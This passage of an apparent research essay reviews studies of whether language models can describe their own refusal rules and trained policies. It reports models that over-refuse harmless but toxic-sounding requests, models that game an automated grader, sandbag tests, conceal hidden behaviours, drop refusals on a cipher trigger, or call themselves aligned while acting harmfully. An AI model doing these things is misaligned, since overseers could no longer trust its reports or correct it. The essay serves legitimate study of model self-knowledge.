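Mittal concedes that the questions may have pushed models toward absolute claims. The models were asked for concrete, testable criteria and told that a test would follow. The category names may also have contributed. In "Crime instructions (burglary)", for example, one prompt asked how to persuade a neighbor that part of the neighbor's yard belongs to the user. A model's stated rule against helping burglars could be sincere even if it was not meant to cover such a request.

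The score also measures little about the content of the rules. Whether a model's stated rule is absolute, conditional or adaptive, the model is expected to refuse every SORRY-Bench prompt, because none of those prompts supplies an excuse. The score is therefore close to a refusal rate, and a model that refused everything would score very well without any self-knowledge. This may explain much of the result for o4-mini, which also refused 100% of the prompts in a test of harmless requests that sound toxic. Mittal also counted a request as refused when the cloud provider's filter blocked it before the model could reply.

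GPT-4.1's second place is weak for a different reason. The model stated adaptive rules in 32 categories and violated them only about 113 times in total. At an average score of 0.64, that implies roughly ten prompts per category, compared with about 200 for an absolute rule. GPT-4.1's adaptive rules seem not to have been tested with the reworded prompts. On absolute rules alone it scored 0.32, not far above DeepSeek's 0.26 and Llama's 0.21.

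Mislabeled replies could make the scores too low. Mittal first sorted the replies using a list of refusal phrases and counted long replies with none of these phrases as compliance. Mittal's examples from the list are in English, so the method may have missed refusals in other languages. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the unclear replies and classified the rules, although it was one of the models under test. When GPT-4o classified the rules again, it agreed in 87% of cases, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini.

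o4-mini gave no testable rule in 13 categories, sometimes because it refused to answer. When asked for its policy on hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that. It may still have a rule for hate speech. It may have learned to decline questions about its policies, or it may have reacted to the topic as it would to a harmful request.

### Why a single case is easier than a rule

The two experiments used different models, prompts and scores, so 95.7% and 0.25 are not directly comparable. Most of Gondil's requests were also clear cases, while most of Mittal's were reworded to be difficult. Even so, models are probably better at predicting whether they will refuse a given request than at stating their rules.

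When a model predicts its response to a request, it can process the request much as it would if it had to reply, so any internal states that track harm or lead to refusal could also inform the prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) suggest that models predict their own behavior in roughly this way, which they call *self-simulation*. A model asked to state its rule for refusing has no specific request to process and must summarize how it would respond to thousands of requests.

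Blandfort and Pawar (2026) offer a similar explanation in *Strangers to Themselves*. A single run represents the reply it produces, but not how often the model refuses across many prompts. That rate exists only in the model's parameters, as a tendency to respond in certain ways.

Suppose a model refuses 65 of 100 requests in some category and correctly predicts each of its 100 responses. The rule "I always refuse" would still be right for only 65 of them, and a better rule might not fit into a sentence if the other 35 differ in many small ways. A model can therefore predict its refusals case by case without being able to state the rule they follow, so a poorly stated rule is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the boundary internally.

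### Predicting refusals from public norms

The main objection to treating these results as evidence of self-knowledge is that one can predict most refusals without knowing anything about the particular model. Anyone who has read about chatbots knows that they decline to help build bombs and will explain how vaccines work. A model is trained on a great deal of text about chatbots, so it could use the same general knowledge to predict its own refusals.

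In Gondil's data, the models refused 0.3% of requests at the third level of harm and 57% at the fourth. If they answered everything at the lowest two levels and refused everything at the highest, a rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest would be right about 93% of the time. That matches Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at predicting its own refusals and beats that of GPT-5.2 and Llama, though the rule uses only the harm levels that Gondil assigned. Gondil concludes that safety training gives models partial access to their representations of harm, but accuracy alone can't support that conclusion.

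Philosophers call what is missing *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behavior. It also describes a language model that could report its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is. The model did not have privileged access to the setting, because another model that saw the same prompt and text could infer it just as well.

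*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports the same problem in an experiment on activations. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. The model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to, which seemed to show that it had access to its own activations. But simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the sentences' words, without access to later layers, did as well as the model or better. When the groups had nothing to do with the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

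A classifier of this kind would probably predict refusals well too, since counting words and short phrases is enough to separate most malicious prompts from benign ones.

### Another model's predictions as a control

If a model has privileged access, it should predict its own behavior better than another model with the same evidence. Binder and colleagues tested this on a range of simple behaviors. They fine-tuned Llama 70B to answer questions about its own replies, such as what the second character would be, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, so model strength alone doesn't explain the advantage.

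The advantage disappeared on a question more closely related to refusal. When the researchers asked both models whether Llama would give way to hints or to a user's doubts, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review. Refusals may be easier to predict, because they usually show in the first few words of a reply.

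No one seems to have published this control for predictions of refusal. It would require asking another model, such as GPT-5.2, whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will refuse each request, and comparing its accuracy with Sonnet's accuracy in predicting its own refusals. Studies of other behaviors in newer models give some idea of what to expect.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behavior. In one example of such an edit, renaming two parameters in a piece of code nearly eliminated Gemma 3's error in describing what the code does. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behavior and each other's. Training improved the predictions, but each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

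Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest comparison, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, misusing a tool or lying, and how those rates changed from one situation to another. They then asked for predictions and correlated them with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

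| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The models did better when they saw the actual questions, which fits the idea that specific cases are easier than general descriptions. But asking about the model itself produced no more accurate answers than asking about AI agents in general. Larger models did not clearly do better. The models' predictions about themselves did add a little information beyond what other models' behavior provided, so Blandfort and Pawar's results don't completely rule out self-knowledge.

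The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general. A similar tendency could explain why Llama predicted too many refusals and why several of Mittal's models claimed to have rules without exceptions, since in both cases the models described themselves as more cautious than they are.

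### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Some results point the other way, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without fine-tuning, models predicted their own responses better than other models did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a reply and which side the model would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.

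Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which models give different answers, and this may matter more than the choice of models. If all models behave alike, general knowledge is enough to predict any of them and self-knowledge has nothing to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know about a particular model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)² = 0.56. It was about 0.04 for which exam subjects a model finds hard and about 0.97 for some tests of whether agents follow a policy.

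The share is probably small for blatantly harmful requests, because nearly all chat models refuse them. A good test of whether a model knows its own boundary would use requests that some models refuse and others answer. Mittal's results suggest that such requests are common, at least when requests are reworded.

The most relevant positive evidence comes from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which studied refusal directly. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B requests along with a stated role for the user, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher, and asked whether its response would change without the role. Before training, at most 18% of the model's answers were exactly right. The researchers then trained it on correct answers about its original behavior, while also training it to keep behaving as before.

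Its behavior shifted slightly anyway, so some of the answers it had learned from were no longer accurate. When its old and new behavior called for different answers, the model described its new behavior 63% of the time. It had never seen a correct answer about the new behavior, so it can't have been repeating what it learned. The figure was 79% on a task that tested whether hints changed its answers, and 82% on one that tested whether it flattered users.

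On the task with hints, Guo and colleagues also patched activations from one prompt into another. Patches that changed the model's answer tended to change its account of that answer in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. One would expect this if the model describes its behavior partly by reusing the process that produces it. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on the new behavior, described that behavior less accurately than the model itself did. The same comparison on refusals would test more directly whether a model has privileged access to its own boundary.

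## How a trained policy becomes something a model can describe

Developers teach refusal with thousands of examples, so nobody knows exactly which rule a chat model should state when asked about its own limits. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a narrow policy into a model and then asking the model about it. Some models describe the policy correctly even though no training example stated it, an ability known as *behavioral self-awareness*. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces this ability.

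### Three policies learned from examples

Their tasks come from earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues. In one, a Gemma model learned to choose gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller certain payments. In another, a Qwen model learned to write code with security flaws. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted how often the answers matched the behavior they had been trained to show.

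In the remaining task, a word game, the model has to get a partner to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself or revealing its aim. It wins only if the partner says the word and can't guess that it was the target. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model which word it wanted the user to say, for instance by having it pick from a list of ten.

The game resembles a refusal boundary more than the other tasks do, because it contains a prohibition. A model that avoids "ring" during the game and names it when the researchers ask has learned both what it must not say and when that applies. But Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how often the trained models obeyed the prohibition. Their questions also concern the word the model is trained to elicit, so a correct answer shows that the model can report its goal, but not necessarily that it can report the prohibition.

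### A change along one vector

The researchers trained the models with *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behavior while its original parameters stay fixed. For an input x, part of a layer normally computes Wx, where W is a table of parameters. The smallest kind of adapter changes this to

Wx + s(a · x)b,

where a and b are learned vectors and s is a constant. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only add more or less of the vector b. Bozoukov and colleagues put one such adapter in a single layer and compared it with much larger adapters in every layer. They also replaced the adapter with one fixed vector, which they either extracted from the adapter's effect on the activations or trained from scratch.

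| Share of answers that described the trained policy | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Large adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| One vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The last row is the most surprising because the researchers trained that vector only to make the example responses more likely, yet it also changed how the model described itself.

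Bozoukov and colleagues give no rates for the models before training, so it is unclear how much of each figure the training produced. Guessing from a list of ten words would succeed 10% of the time, but the other questions have no obvious chance rate. The table also covers only what the models said about themselves. It doesn't show whether the steered models took more gambles or wrote worse code, so it can't confirm the paper's claim that the vectors recover nearly all of the training's effect on behavior.

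### Separate shifts for risk and code

Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately to gamble and to write insecure code, and the resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular. When both came from the same method, their cosine similarity was within 0.02 of zero. If training had activated a general capacity for self-knowledge, the vectors should have been roughly the same. They also didn't transfer between tasks. With a risk vector, the model described its code as insecure in at most 22% of answers, and with a code vector, it described itself as risk-seeking in at most 11%. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain.

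The low cosine is weak evidence for this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that let a model identify an unnamed mathematical function from examples. Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity with each other. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed the part of each risk vector that overlapped with a code vector, and the risk vectors still worked. But they were very likely to keep working, because even the pair with the largest overlap had a cosine of only −0.27, and removing that overlap leaves 96% of the vector's length.

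The failure to transfer is better evidence, but it only rules out a general self-reporting ability that training creates. The untrained model may already have such an ability, with training changing what there is to report. In that case, the vectors for "risky" and "insecure code" would not need to be similar, even if the same later layers turned both into descriptions.

### One adapter for many policies

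*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for such a shared route. The researchers made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it describe its own behavior. The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had trained by different methods. Of 56 models that had a hidden behavior and had been further trained not to admit it, 50 described the behavior correctly at least some of the time with the adapter.

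One of their tests used nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally otherwise. An automated summary of the answers the models gave with the adapter attached identified the loss of refusals in 58% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's training had not included any models trained this way. However, the answers didn't mention that the loss of refusals depended on the cipher.

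The result was similar for a model that other researchers had trained to exploit an automated grader's flaws. With the adapter, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 implanted habits but never the aim that connected them.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have, because even a very small intervention works. In a smaller Qwen model, one fixed vector in one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, which makes it less likely that each policy has its own isolated form of self-awareness. But the adapter also produces many false reports. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported doing so in 33% of their answers, while similar models that did not do this still reported it in 16%. The adapter seems partly to supply plausible confessions from its own training, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it produces introspection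 in the strict sense.

### One shift with two effects

A model could describe its policy correctly without storing any rule. Wang and colleagues examined the vectors an adapter adds to Gemma 3 12B after training on risky or safe choices. Nearly all of these vectors lay along one line, across both a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they translated the vector for safe choices into words, the results included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They hypothesize that the model already represents caution, that many parts of the network use this representation, and that training pushes the activations toward it.

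In a toy model, one entry of the activation represents risk. One part of the model makes choices, and another answers questions about preferences. If the entry exceeds 1, the first part takes the gamble and the second outputs "risk". The entry starts at 0, and training adds 2 to it everywhere, so the trained model takes the gamble and describes itself as preferring risk. This description is true, even though the model holds no rule such as "always take the gamble" and the part that answers questions gets no input from the part that chooses. In Yetman's terms, the model's behavior conforms to a rule, but the model does not act in virtue of that rule.

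In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey draws a different conclusion from the same findings. Lindsey argues that a model that describes a learned preference must be using privileged access to its own internals, and that the success of a single vector suggests a partly introspective mechanism. "Must" is too strong, because the toy model gives the right answer with no mechanism for examining itself. But its answer does depend on the same internal state as its behavior, not on general knowledge about chatbots. Whether that counts as introspection depends on whether introspection requires a separate process that monitors the state.

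Lindsey also cites an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain by a single shift. They trained GPT-4o to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes of the options. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Moving toward one familiar concept, such as risk, wouldn't be enough, because the model has to report several arbitrary quantities. It could still have learned a separate shift for each attribute.

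A refusal boundary is a conditional policy, because the model declines some requests and answers others. Wang and colleagues tried a conditional version of the gambling task, in which the model takes risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Adding a vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger, was enough to produce this behavior almost perfectly on new examples. The vector apparently worked by changing which earlier words the model attended to. But the trained model did worse than the original when asked whether its behavior depended on a trigger. So a model can follow a conditional policy accurately without being able to describe it, at least with this small model and these training methods.

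### Keeping a prohibition without being able to list it

If training only pushes a concept up or down, it should change what a model says about other people as well as about itself. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, asked about both. Agarwal trained a small Llama model to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version was trained to imitate recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients, and the other was rewarded for leaving them out. Neither version's training included a statement of the rule. Agarwal then asked both versions questions about 100 new dishes.

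| | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of its own ingredients with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Lists of a chef's ingredients with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it named as ones it avoids, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Both versions followed the prohibition but became worse at naming the ingredients it covered. They also omitted those ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. They seem to have learned to suppress certain words regardless of who is cooking, rather than to follow a rule about their own conduct.

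This fits the one-shift account, and it suggests when a model will describe its policy accurately. Training a model to gamble pushes it toward the word "risk", which is also the right answer to a question about its policy, whereas training it to avoid garlic pushes it away from the word it needs to report the prohibition. The word game fits less neatly, because a model that had only learned to suppress "ring" should also fail to name it afterwards. The goal of the game, which is to steer the conversation toward rings, may push the model back toward the word.

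The naming scores make the failure look slightly worse than it was. Agarwal asked about one dish at a time and only about ingredients that a traditional cook would use, so the right answer rarely included all five. But the decline from the untrained model's score is real, and 20 training examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients didn't reverse it.

Agarwal also reports that the model can say with 87.8% accuracy what it would cook, and concludes that it has trouble only with listing its constraints. This figure is doubtful because it comes from an analysis in which the model's recipes omitted garlic only 19% of the time. The trained versions omitted all five ingredients from more than 90% of their recipes, so the two results can't describe the same behavior. Naming the ingredients one would use is also close to the trained behavior, so accuracy would be weak evidence that the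 model knows a rule.

### Harmful models that rate themselves as harmful

Safety-relevant behavior is a harder test, because training can change it in ways that don't appear in the training examples. Models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become harmful on unrelated topics, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

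At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. They gave some ratings as a number or a choice between two words. They gave others by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully misaligned, the average self-rating was 0.04 before the harmful training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after retraining.

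Self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness across 15 models. The models fall into three groups: three originals, six harmful versions and six retrained ones. If both measures put the originals lowest, the retrained models in the middle and the harmful ones highest, but ordered the models within each group at random, the expected correlation would already be 0.87. The result therefore shows that self-ratings differ between stages of training, but it can't show that they track differences between models at the same stage.

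Retraining also changed the models' words more than their conduct, at least for the models trained on trivia:

| | Trivia: harmful version | Trivia: retrained | Code: harmful version | Code: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Harmful intentions chosen | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The largest GPT-4.1 model recovered almost fully from the trivia training, and its measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. After retraining, the two smaller models described themselves as much less harmful but still gave many harmful answers.

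The trivia results may have a simpler explanation. These models had learned to answer questions wrongly, and "harmful" is the wrong answer when an ordinary assistant is asked whether it is harmless or harmful. Retraining on correct answers would then correct the models' self-ratings whether or not it improved their behavior. The models trained on code, which had not learned to give wrong answers, rated themselves less harmful and chose far fewer harmful intentions, consistent with this explanation. But they also behaved less harmfully, so their self-ratings could instead reflect their behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may teach a model to describe itself as misaligned without any introspection.

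### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that how well a model's self-description matches its behavior depends on its training data. They trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on different harmful datasets, then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which one it resembled.

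The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports chose the badly behaved system in 96% to 100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the well-behaved system every time. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, these last three models gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, compared with 87% to 93% for the first three.

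Taking the worst of ten answers makes rare behavior look common. A model that answered each question harmfully one time in ten would also reach 65%, so the model trained on insecure code may have described its usual answers correctly. The same explanation doesn't work for the security and legal models, which were at least as harmful by this measure as the models that chose the other description.

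The models' judgments about their own answers split the same way. Weckauff and colleagues paired each answer with an invented one of opposite harmfulness, then asked the model which it would be more likely to give. When its own answer was very harmful, the financial-advice model picked it 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its own harmless answers 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a weaker version of the whole pattern.

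The contradiction was only partial, because the three models that chose the well-behaved system rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41 misaligned on numerical and similar scales, compared with 0.04 for the original. These results are also consistent with those of Bozoukov and colleagues, whose insecure-code model usually reported that its code was insecure. A model may be able to describe the narrow behavior it was trained on but not the broader change in character that came with it.

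In every version, the direction that separated harmful from harmless answers was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. This doesn't rule out a single shift that changes both conduct and self-description, because one shift can have a component along each of two perpendicular directions. If conduct is the first entry of an activation and self-description the second, training that adds (2, 2) changes both, while training that adds (2, 0.3) changes mainly conduct. A single shift that changes both could therefore still explain the models whose words match their conduct, but it can't explain every model, because harmful training sometimes leaves self-description mostly unchanged. The directions also came from different kinds of text, free answers and ratings, which could by itself make them look unrelated.

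Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model that describes its own behavior accurately may simply be staying in character. On their account, training on bad advice makes the model play a malicious assistant, and such an assistant would say that it is malicious, so the model doesn't need access to its own states. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that there is usually one consistent character. When they asked harmful models "Who are you?" 100 times, most of the models gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code identified itself normally, but not when the researchers told it to answer as a Python string. Its self-description apparently depended on how closely the question resembled its training data. If that is common, asking a model about itself in ordinary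 conversation may miss a policy that appears only in other settings.

### Refusal training and self-report

A model may also fail to describe itself because it has learned to decline such questions. The best evidence for this comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which studies reports about momentary internal states in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It answered yes in 10.8% of these trials and never when they had not added a vector.

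After the researchers ablated the refusal direction, the model answered yes in 63.8% of trials with an injected concept and 7.3% of trials without one. It also detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Four other models gave similar results. The researchers propose that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that ablation weakens this tendency. Fine-tuning models to affirm such states had a similar effect, which supports this explanation.

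The increase doesn't show that ablation made the model better at detecting anything. After ablation, its sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8. Before ablation, the measured false alarm rate was zero, so d′ can't be computed. If the true rate was one in a thousand, d′ was already about 1.85, and ablation only made the model more likely to say yes. If the true rate was one in a hundred, d′ was about 1.1, and ablation did improve detection.

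Refusal and detection appear to be separate inside the model. Some features promote the answer "No" by default, and an injected concept activates earlier features that suppress them. This arrangement remained after the ablation. The direction that best distinguished detected concepts from undetected ones was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.09. Base models could not detect injections and answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was anything to detect. In Olmo 3.1, which the researchers tested at several stages of its training, the ability appeared during preference tuning.

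A trained vector gave clearer evidence of unused ability. It raised detection of concepts outside its training by about 75 percentage points without producing any false alarms, so a greater willingness to say yes can't explain the improvement.

This makes it somewhat more plausible that o4-mini could have described its policy on hate speech when it declined to. But noticing an unusual activation is different from describing how one responds across thousands of requests, and the researchers warn that results from their artificial setup may not extend to other kinds of introspection.

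Blandfort and Pawar found a similar divide when they fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies, while training on overall rates improved reports of those rates but not predictions from the actual test questions. In both cases, the training also changed the behavior the models were learning to describe, so some of what they learned was out of date.
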